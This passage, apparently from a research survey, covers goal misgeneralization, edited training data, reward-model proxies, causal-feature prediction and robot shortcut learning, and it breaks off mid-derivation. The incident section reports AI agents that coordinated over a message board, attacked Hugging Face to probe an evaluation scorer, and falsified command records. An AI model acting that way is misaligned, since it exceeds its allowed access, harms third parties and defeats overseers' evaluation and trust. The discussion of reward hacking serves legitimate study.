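A single proxy may not explain everything an agent does. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment where they could specify some goals to the agent explicitly but not others. Agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choices were often inexplicable. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. One could test this by changing only one feature of a level and checking whether the agent switches goals.

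*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which looked for patterns in such choices. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Twelve agents learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 were trained on one object and then on another. Within each stage, the object's colour and shape always appeared together, so that stage's rewards could not show which of them mattered.

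Each agent then faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times each, including objects with colours and shapes it had never seen. The researchers fitted a score to every object for each agent and used the scores to predict its choices in pairs held out from the fitting. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of those pairs. The agents' preferences were thus fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required them to be.

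Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with a mouse trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The particular shapes and colours may matter, since Brown and Young also found that some had more influence than others.

Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the goal's value to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4, all features start at 0, and the agent learns about each feature equally fast.

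| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After training on the red cross, red and cross each have a value of 2. The black cross therefore starts the second stage with a value of 2, and training adds 2 more, split equally between black and cross. Red keeps its value, cross gains value, and black gains less than it would have without the first stage. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their agents.

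The full model also lets the agent learn about some features faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. When fitted to agents trained in one stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. Each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same type of network and learning algorithm.

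Because old preferences persist, a designer who checks only the final stage of training could miss part of the explanation for an agent's behaviour. An agent could go for red objects because of levels it played much earlier.

### What moving an object reveals about the agent

If an experimenter moves the coin and the agent's path stays the same, the coin's position did not affect the path in those levels. This does not establish what inside the agent produces the behaviour, or whether anything there represents a goal.

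Langosco and colleagues looked more closely at the two parts of their CoinRun agent. The *actor* chose the movements, and the *critic* estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. In 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and adding a coin made no significant difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although in a typical episode the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

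These tests support describing the agent's behaviour as "move right" rather than "move to the wall". They also make it hard to say that the agent as a whole had one goal, because its two parts responded to different features.

To check the formal definition of goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues generated paths in a grid world and calculated how likely each was to come from a goal-directed agent. A path to the place where the goal used to be scored 0.9999, while a path that mostly wandered at random scored 0.07. But the goal-directed paths came from a rule that took the shortest route to a chosen square, not from a trained network. The calculation can therefore classify behaviour as goal-directed without any evidence of a learned goal inside the system.

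The other half of the definition is vague. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally specify how low the reward must be. Armstrong and colleagues' ordinary agent got the coin in 59% of levels. That might not seem low to a reader who doesn't know that a policy of moving right gets it in 55.5%.

Brown and Young's scores have a similar limitation. They summarize the choices of a network with 4.8 million parameters, but a good summary may not correspond to anything the network stores.

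Researchers can look beyond an agent's behaviour by training one whose rule people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained in a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the policy could solve that layout but had not learned the general task of reaching the goal. Levels with the goal and lava in other places tested this separately. The CoinRun agents were neural networks that took in raw images, so people could not read their rules in this way.

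## Experiments with edited examples and learned reward models

Moving the coin changes only one thing about a level. An editor can do something similar to a text by changing only the words that its label depends on. If the editor turns a positive film review into a negative one but leaves the word "romantic" in place, that word now appears once with each label and can't help a model tell the labels apart. The editor only has to know what makes a review positive and doesn't need a list of misleading words.

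### Editing reviews and sentence pairs

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to edit about 2,500 film reviews. Workers had to revise each review so that the opposite label fitted, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers then trained classifiers on the original reviews, the edited ones or both. The table gives the accuracy of a simple word-based classifier and of BERT.

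| Training reviews | Word-based, original tests | Word-based, edited tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The word-based classifier trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on edited ones. Training only on edited reviews caused the reverse problem. "Horror" is associated with negative reviews in the originals and with positive ones after editing flips the sentiment, so the association disappears only when the two sets are combined. BERT lost much less accuracy, perhaps because these patterns did not hold throughout its larger pretraining data.

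Models trained on edited reviews have an advantage on edited test reviews, so tests on unedited text are more informative. BERT trained on the mixed set of original and edited reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on Twitter posts and 89.4% on Yelp reviews. When trained on the same number of reviews, all of them original, it scored 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3%.

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, which uses the same three labels as MNLI. Each pair consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis labeled 69% of the original pairs correctly, even though the label is meant to depend on how the two sentences relate. When the researchers trained it only on edited pairs, its accuracy fell to about a third, as expected from guessing. The edited data paired the same hypothesis with several premises and different labels,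 so the hypothesis alone no longer predicted the label.

The method assumes that the edits change whatever the label depends on. Kaushik and colleagues checked part of this by having other workers confirm the new labels of the sentence pairs, and they discarded about 9% of the data. But a correct new label shows only that the editor changed enough to flip it. There are usually many ways to make a review negative, and an editor needs only one. When two workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 26% on average, and by 16% in the longest reviews.

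### Edited examples against new ones

Writing an edited example takes time that the same worker could spend writing a new one, so Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared training sets of equal size in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, separately on 8,300 sentence pairs made up of 1,700 originals and their edited versions, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone.

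On MNLI, whose sentences come from more varied sources, training on the edited set worked better than training on the 1,700 originals but no better than training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the edits may have helped simply by adding variety. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 21,500 in the originals and 60,200 in the ordinary set of equal size.

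On one test, models trained on the edited set did worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test added the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis without changing its meaning. Inserting "not" is a quick way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise, and Huang and colleagues suspect that such edits strengthened an existing association between negation and contradiction. If so, the editors' habit of inserting "not" had become a proxy feature.

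### How an unedited cause comes to look irrelevant

Suppose that remarks about the acting, remarks about the plot, and a word for the genre all correlate with a film review's label, but only the genre word is misleading. An editor flips each label by rewriting only the remarks about the acting, which can produce a coherent review of a gripping plot ruined by bad actors.

| Part of the review | Matches the label in originals | In edited versions | In both together |
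|---|---|---|---|
| Acting remarks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Plot remarks | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| Genre word | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The edits remove the association with genre, as intended, but also the association with the plot. Training on the combined set therefore doesn't reward a model for using either, even though remarks about the plot are nearly as predictive as remarks about the acting.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse the effect of training on edited examples in a linear model. If the edits change every robust feature by the right amount, training on the original and edited examples together gives exactly the predictor that ignores spurious features. If the edits change only some robust features, the remaining ones become indistinguishable from spurious features, and the resulting predictor can be worse than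 one trained without edits.

For example, suppose the robust features together are as informative as the spurious ones, and error is the average squared difference from the ideal predictor's output once the spurious correlation is gone. Training without edits gives an error of about 0.17. Training on the combined set gives 0.30 if the edited features carry a quarter of the robust signal, but 0.03 if they carry 90%.

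Joshi and He then sorted real SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

| Training data | Tested on word replacements | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

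Both kinds of edit improved performance on new edits of the same kind and worsened it on the others. Using more kinds of edit, with the total held at 1,400 examples, improved accuracy on MNLI.

Incomplete edits don't always do harm. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training on word replacements also raised accuracy on changes of quantity, from 61.0% to 70.8%. The researchers had mixed only 683 edited examples into a training set of 9,427, so most of the data still showed how the unedited features affected the answers.

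Joshi and He found that SNLI edits improved accuracy on MNLI only while the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, which fits the null result of Huang and colleagues with 8,300 examples. Joshi and He also confirmed the problem with negation. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training with edits and 63.3% after training without them.

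Results may have been better on the film reviews because reviewers express their opinion in many places in a long review, so an editor has to change more passages. None of these experiments varied text length while holding the task fixed, so this remains a guess.

### From an answer to a preference label

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, so the reward model stands in for the objective. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

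$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

If the scores differ by 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time.

Let $Q$ be the prompt, $C$ the features of the answers that the designer wants to reward, such as accuracy, $S$ their other features, such as length, $U$ the rater and $L$ the preference label. The basic graph is

$$Q \rightarrow C \rightarrow L \leftarrow U, \qquad Q \rightarrow S.$$

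$S$ can be associated with $L$ in two ways. Whatever makes an answer accurate may also make it long, so preferred answers tend to be longer even though raters ignore length. This association is spurious in the causal sense. Alternatively, raters may prefer long answers, which adds an arrow from $S$ to $L$. Length then causes the label, and an experiment that varied length would confirm this, much as covering the box made the camera's reading look like the right thing to pursue.

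Flattery can also arise in both ways. When a user is right, an accurate answer agrees with them, so agreement and accuracy coincide. Raters may also enjoy being told they are right.

Differences among raters can create another association. Suppose doctors rate all the medical answers and care about accuracy, while members of the public rate everything else and care about warmth. The reward model will learn that accuracy matters mainly for medical questions. The labels can't show whether this is due to the subject or to the raters, because no doctor rated a non-medical answer.

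*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) also takes a causal perspective on preference data. Identifying the effect of length on raters' choices requires the same kind of conditions as identifying the effect of the doctor's treatment. The data must include long and short answers of equal quality, and no unrecorded factor may influence both the length of the answers raters see and their choices. Randomly assigning answers to raters removes any link between rater and length, but someone still has to produce answers that differ in length and not in quality.

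Most causal methods for reward models assume that the correct causal graph is known. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the content of a prompt and response into factors that determine the true reward and factors, such as length, that do not influence it, then trains the reward model to filter out the latter. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes remedies that weaken the influence of spurious features from those that strengthen the influence of intended ones.

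### Accurate reward models that produce poor policies

A reward model can predict preferences very well and still be a bad objective. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots whose true reward they could read in the program.

The experiment used a robot that already did the task well, with different amounts of random movement mixed into its behaviour. This gave 324 recordings of varying quality, which form 52,326 pairs. In each pair, the recording with the higher true reward was labelled as better. A network learned a reward from these preferences, and a new policy was then trained on that reward.

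| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Policy's success, learned reward | Policy's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a patient's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the poor policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did (277 versus 124 in the feeding task). The reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the reward it was given, and the fault was in the learned reward.

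The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, none of which showed spinning that fast. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the result, which is good evidence that the reward model had relied on them.

Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, which moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Let $x$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, so that $x$ is negative behind it. Ignoring the other parts of the reward, the true rule and the learned one were roughly

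$$r_{\text{true}} = -|x|, \qquad r_{\text{learned}} = -x.$$

The rules agree whenever the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in nearly all the recordings. When the spoon is five centimetres behind the mouth, the true rule gives $-5$ and the learned rule gives $+5$. The spoon's position does cause the reward, so this was not causal confusion in the strict sense. The network used the right variable but learned the wrong formula, and the data contained too few cases that could have corrected it. As with the surplus keys, a method that only removes non-causal features would not fix the error.

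Tien and colleagues also hid a cause from the reward model, which could no longer observe what happened to the food. The feeding policy's success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same limited view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. The robot could therefore do the task without the hidden information, but the reward model needed it to learn the objective.

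More data helped in a simpler task, in which a simulated cheetah earns reward almost entirely for its forward speed. The reward model received this speed directly as input. With 780 preferences, the learned reward ranked a worse policy above the good one, but with 52,326 it ranked the good policy higher.

Larger networks did not reliably help. On a standard measure of the distance between reward functions, one large network was closer to the true reward than a small one in the recorded situations (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it in the situations that the policies reached during training (0.707 against 0.598).

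Two other remedies failed. Penalizing the policy for leaving the recorded situations made the results worse. To supply the missing cases, the researchers also repeatedly collected behaviour from the latest policy, labelled it with the true reward and retrained both networks. After 50 rounds, the reward model's predictions were still accurate, but the policy was still poor. The researchers describe this test as preliminary, and more rounds or longer retraining might have worked.

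These experiments show that a high score on held-out preferences is weak evidence that a reward model has learned the right causes, even when the labels are almost perfect. No people took part, so the experiments provide no evidence about the habits of human raters.

### Penalizing length, flattery and other proxies

*Beyond Reward Hacking* tests the penalties of Veitch and colleagues on reward models built from the small language model Llama-3 8B. It groups answers by a suspected proxy, such as length. The marginal penalty compares rewards between groups using all the answers, while the conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for preferred and rejected answers.

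To test for flattery, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt.

| Reward model | Prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
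| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The paper derives only the marginal penalty, using a graph in which the answer causes the label. In this test, however, the researchers placed the phrase according to the label, so the label came before the phrase. The theorem on causal direction therefore favours the conditional penalty.

The causal assumption held by construction because the researchers had planted the phrase themselves. Despite its name, the test measures reliance on that phrase, not a willingness to sacrifice the truth to flatter someone. Every prompt contained the user's tentative guess, and the guess was always correct, so telling the user "you are right" was true.

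Neither penalty was best in every test. On Yelp reviews, where mentions of price were correlated with positive labels, the conditional penalty raised accuracy on reviews that did not mention price from 59% to 97%. On film reviews that mentioned music, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy from 74% to 56%, while the marginal penalty raised it to 88%. In a test of discrimination by age, race and gender, the average score (lower is better) was 0.121 for the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal penalty.

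In the length experiment, stronger penalties made the reward models rank shorter answers higher, and the resulting policies generally won more comparisons than policies trained with a simple length penalty. The test relied on the assumption that length has no legitimate bearing on quality. But a hard question may need a long answer, and a penalty that makes rewards independent of length doesn't distinguish necessary detail from padding.

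### Rewriting answers along the intended features

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that avoids naming the proxies. Crome uses a language model to identify the features that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and then creates two kinds of training pair.

To make a *causal pair*, a language model rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these features, changing as little else as possible. The better version is labeled as preferred. A *neutral pair* consists of two answers placed under an unrelated question and labeled as a tie, because neither answers it. Crome keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is uncertain about.

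The two kinds of pair complement each other. Suppose that making an answer clearer also makes it 50 words longer, and that the reward model adds $a$ for the clarity and $b$ for each extra word. The causal pair requires only that $a + 50b$ be positive, which also holds for a model that rewards only length. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, the clarity has no value, so labeling them a tie requires that $50b = 0$.

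A feature missing from the list does less harm in a causal pair than an unedited cause does in film reviews. Both answers in the pair have the same amount of the missing feature, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula and the pair gives no evidence about it. The neutral pairs are riskier. If raters value courtesy whatever the question but it is not on the list, ties between polite and rude answers train the reward model to ignore it.

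Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4% over ordinary baselines. The largest gains were 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. RewardBench measures how well a model predicts which answer is better, and the experiments of Tien and colleagues give some reason for caution about that measure. But Crome also did better when the reward model had to pick the best of many candidate answers, which is more likely to expose its errors.

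Srivastava and colleagues base Crome on an explicit causal assumption that the true reward depends only on the question and the listed features, and that this dependence would stay the same with other raters. Better benchmark scores make the list of features more plausible, but they can't establish that it is complete.

### Measuring what a reward model responds to

Developers can also use rewritten answers to test a finished reward model. *RATE* (2024) estimates a feature's causal effect on the reward, so they can check whether the model responds to what they intended. This tests the model rather than the raters, and it does not require assuming which features ought to matter.

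The method needs good rewrites. Suppose a language model shortens an answer and also tidies its grammar, and the score rises by 0.2. If the tidying added 0.5, the shortening lowered the score by 0.3, and comparing the rewrite with the original would get even the direction of the length effect wrong. One correction is to have the language model rewrite the short version back to the original length. Both rewrites then have tidy grammar, so the difference between their scores is closer to the effect of length alone. This correction assumes that the second rewrite changes nothing else, which someone can check by reading a sample.

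Human raters could judge the same pairs. If they were indifferent to length when quality was equal, a reward model that favoured long answers would have learned a spurious association, which better data could correct. If they preferred the longer version, the model would have learned their preference correctly. A designer who still wanted short answers would have to overrule the raters, and could not justify that choice with a causal analysis of their labels.

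## Observations outside controlled experiments

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew which feature was the proxy because they had planted it or chosen it for study. With public records, large collections of robot demonstrations and logs of working agents, they have to judge which features are causes, and often they can only observe what happens when the setting changes.

### Causal features in public records

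If the causes of an outcome keep their relationship to it across settings while other features don't, a model that uses only the causes should generalize better to new settings. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data for each task come from several domains, so a model can be trained in one and tested in another.

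Researchers sorted the features by hand, using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affected the target and it was hard to argue that the target affected it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affected the target, even if the target might also affect them. In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups.

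| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, former smoking |
| Arguably causal, including the causal ones | 17 | Obesity, diet, exercise |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease |
| All | 25 | |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the old and the new domains. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy when moved to the new domain than models that used only causal features. The causal-feature models lost less accuracy in just one task, predicting hospital deaths, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

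Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones also raised accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them, although models that used anti-causal features alone did extremely badly in two of those tasks. IRM and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it returned a cause in only one.

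Nastl and Hardt first published these results as *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* and later turned the title into a question. They say the results do not contradict the theory, whose assumptions these data probably do not meet.

### Doubts about the sorting

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps in accuracy. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal were among those whose relationship to the target changed most between domains. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. For many non-causal features, the relationship hardly changed, so a model that used them had reliable information that the causal model lacked.

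Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were sorted incorrectly or hidden confounders affected the results. They also criticize Nastl and Hardt for not checking that features were stable before calling them causal. But testing only stable features would come close to assuming the result. A real cause can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved student results much more in Tennessee than in California.

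Nastl and Hardt tried to account for errors in classifying features as causal. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and drew 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions all came from a task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in new domains. That skill is almost certainly a cause, so the exceptions don't support the case for causal features. Still, 500 sets are a tiny fraction of the possible sets when a task has dozens of features.

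The strict causal sets were also very small, with 5 of 7,491 features in each of the two intensive-care tasks. The causes they left out may partly explain their poor performance. *When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, reports accuracy in new domains for the same three kinds of feature set.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
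| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Including the uncertain causes closes most of the gap for decision trees and for an ordinary neural network. The remaining differences are small and go in both directions.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that features that are neither causes nor effects help because they carry information about a hidden confounder. In the café example, 80% of glove-wearers order soup on cold days and 20% on warm days. Suppose the heating is on only when the day is cold, and always then, and the records show whether it was on but omit the weather. The heating doesn't make anyone order soup, but a model that uses it will predict both rates correctly in both cities.

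### How far the domains have to differ

The theoretical guarantee for causal predictors concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large interventions on the features. When the changes are mild, a model that also uses other features may do better. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data, which in a simplified form with one non-causal feature $r$ follow

$$y = ax + sr + \text{noise}.$$

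Here $x$ is the cause, and $s$ is the strength of the association with $r$. (As a structural equation, this would make $r$ a cause as well, so it has to be taken as a description of the data.) Let $x$ and $r$ be independent, and let $r$ and the noise each have variance 1. If $s = 1$ in training, the average squared errors in a new domain are

$$1 + (1-s)^2 \ \text{ using both features}, \qquad 1 + s^2 \ \text{ using } x \text{ alone}.$$

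With no change, the model with both features has an error of 1 and the causal model has an error of 2. If the association reverses, so that $s = -1$, the errors are 5 and 2. The two models tie at $s = 0.5$, so the association has to lose more than half its strength before the causal model has the lower error.

Nastl and Hardt offer a related explanation for their results. If two domains differ only in how common each combination of features is (covariate shift), the best possible prediction for each combination is the same in both, whether or not the features are causes. Standard models may come close to that prediction with plenty of data and few features.

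These comparisons show which models predicted better in the recorded domains. Because nobody intervened on the features, the comparisons don't show which ones are causes. They also don't show how the models would perform under a larger shift. A learner's good performance in several natural settings is weak evidence that it relies on the intended feature, because a learner that relied on a stable proxy would perform just as well.

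### Shortcuts in robot data

Robot demonstrations are expensive, so developers pool data from many laboratories. One such collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million recorded episodes. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 of its component data sets and found that each covered a narrow range of scenes and instructions. The images from different components also had little in common, so the background or camera angle could reveal which laboratory had recorded an episode, and therefore which tasks the robot was likely to perform.

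In a simulated scene, three policies trained on the collection were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one component. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that appeared only in another component. This suggests that something about the scene outweighed the instruction, but it doesn't show whether that was the background, the camera angle or something else. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the specific shortcuts in the collection.

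They also analysed how pooling creates the correlation. Take two equally large data sets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and suppose that task and viewpoint are independent within each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the information that task and viewpoint carry about each other in the pooled data is

$$\frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two data sets, measured in bits. If each has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the result is 1. With two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints in each, $C$ is 4 and the result is 0.5.

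In the second case, the viewpoint still reveals the data set perfectly, but the robot now sees two tasks from the same viewpoint, so it has to use the instruction to choose between them. Variety helps only if it keeps task and viewpoint independent. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in a simulation from two to ten but gave every task its own, one policy's success rate in new combinations fell to zero.

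To test whether a policy on a real robot could use viewpoint as a shortcut, researchers deliberately correlated viewpoint with task in the training data. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a policy already trained on large robot data sets, on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B, then tested it with the pairings swapped. People scored how far the policy performed the task paired with that viewpoint in training instead of the task in the instruction.

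| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third task filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two tasks, plus artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The artificial images supplied the missing combinations directly, but the third task did not, because the policy still never saw either original task from the other viewpoint. A rule that used the instruction for the third task and the viewpoint for the other two would have fitted all the data. The improvement from adding the third task therefore depended partly on how the network generalized. The same was true of the CoinRun agents that learned to collect coins anywhere after training with coins moved only a short way.

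The planted test shows that viewpoint can control what such a policy does and that certain data can prevent this, but it doesn't show that viewpoint explains the Coke can case. Xing and colleagues cite as further support that the developers of two leading policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided Open X-Embodiment in favour of more carefully controlled data. But those policies also differ from earlier ones in other ways, so the effect of the data on their success is confounded.

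### Agents' aims in incident records

An observer who has only the records of an incident has to infer agents' aims without intervening. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answers.

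Besides the agents' actions, the investigators had over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. These records showed that the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answer for any of their tasks, so stolen answers would have added little. They also showed that many agents were confident their own task was impossible to solve as instructed. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in a forbidden way, which gave them a reason to find out how the scorer worked.

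That belief was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An observer who knew this but had not read the agents' reasoning might have concluded that they were not trying to pass. Their behaviour alone could not have shown whether they held a false belief or had a different goal, but their written reasoning shows the belief.

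One agent prepared an experiment on the scorer but removed it before submitting because it decided the benefit was too small to justify the risk to its own result. Other agents ran experiments that could ruin their own results in order to give the group information, so a wish to pass one's own task doesn't explain everything in the records. METR attributes participation in the attack partly to a general inclination to help other agents. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this was the cause.

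A change in an agent's behaviour can be ambiguous even when its timing suggests a motive. An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after others found nothing there that would help it alter its task. This would fit the attack having been only a means to an end. But the transcript ends shortly afterwards, and METR could not rule out that the agent had run out of budget.

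How the transcripts were selected also limits what they show. METR's main set consists of agents that had used the message board. Impossible tasks seem to have driven agents to look for ways to cheat. Since most of the agents were copies of one model, comparing those given impossible tasks with those given solvable ones could test this, but a fair comparison would need the agents that never reached the board. The agents that did reach it varied little in their behavior. Of 533 agents active there for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The report as posted on LessWrong describes one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious.

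About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which agents falsified the record of a command. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents were instances of that model. They also found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. The agents' reasoning may be more candid than their other output, because they showed little sign of disguising it from the scorer, but the reason an agent writes down may not be what caused its action.

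The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier called for investigations to also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and what agents would do in other circumstances. Both questions were outside the scope of this investigation. METR's evidence for its interpretation is what the agents wrote and did under the conditions OpenAI happened to set.

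An informative test would be to rerun the agents after credibly telling them that the scorer checks only the answer. Agents that wanted to pass should then submit the answer and stop, while those that wanted to understand the scorer for its own sake, or to help the group, might carry on. METR could not run this test on the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

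## Where the causal account of learned goals fails

Rerunning the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have tested what they had learned. Most of the theorems concern an earlier stage, when the evidence in training either does or doesn't determine which feature produces the reward. Meeting all their conditions ensures that the data identify the intended feature, but not that the learner acts on it. The agent in the monster grid world failed at this second step, because it kept collecting shields even though its rewards had already separated apples from shields.

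Identifiability depends only on the data and the stated assumptions, but what a network learns also depends on its architecture, training time and optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts its weights). A causal graph of the environment includes none of these.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, because zero separates the positive examples from the negative ones. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

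In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature and 49 banded ones, each of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples, which is an intervention on the input. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 others made no difference.

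The linear and banded features were perfectly correlated, so the data could not have separated them. In another version, the linear feature carried no information in 10% of examples. A network that used it alone could be right at most 95% of the time, while any banded feature would have allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone, although the training data contained plenty of evidence against doing so. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately disturbed inputs helped.

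### A proxy that fades but never disappears

A preference for simple features can't fully explain why learners rely on proxies, because some of those proxies are no simpler than the intended feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show this in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* with a case small enough to solve by hand.

Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$. The intended feature $C$ always equals $y$, and the proxy $W$ equals $y$ in a share $p$ of cases and $-y$ in the rest. The learner's output is $aC + bW$, and its sign is the prediction. The output's size in the correct direction is $a + b$ when the features agree and $a - b$ when they don't. With an exponential loss, the average is

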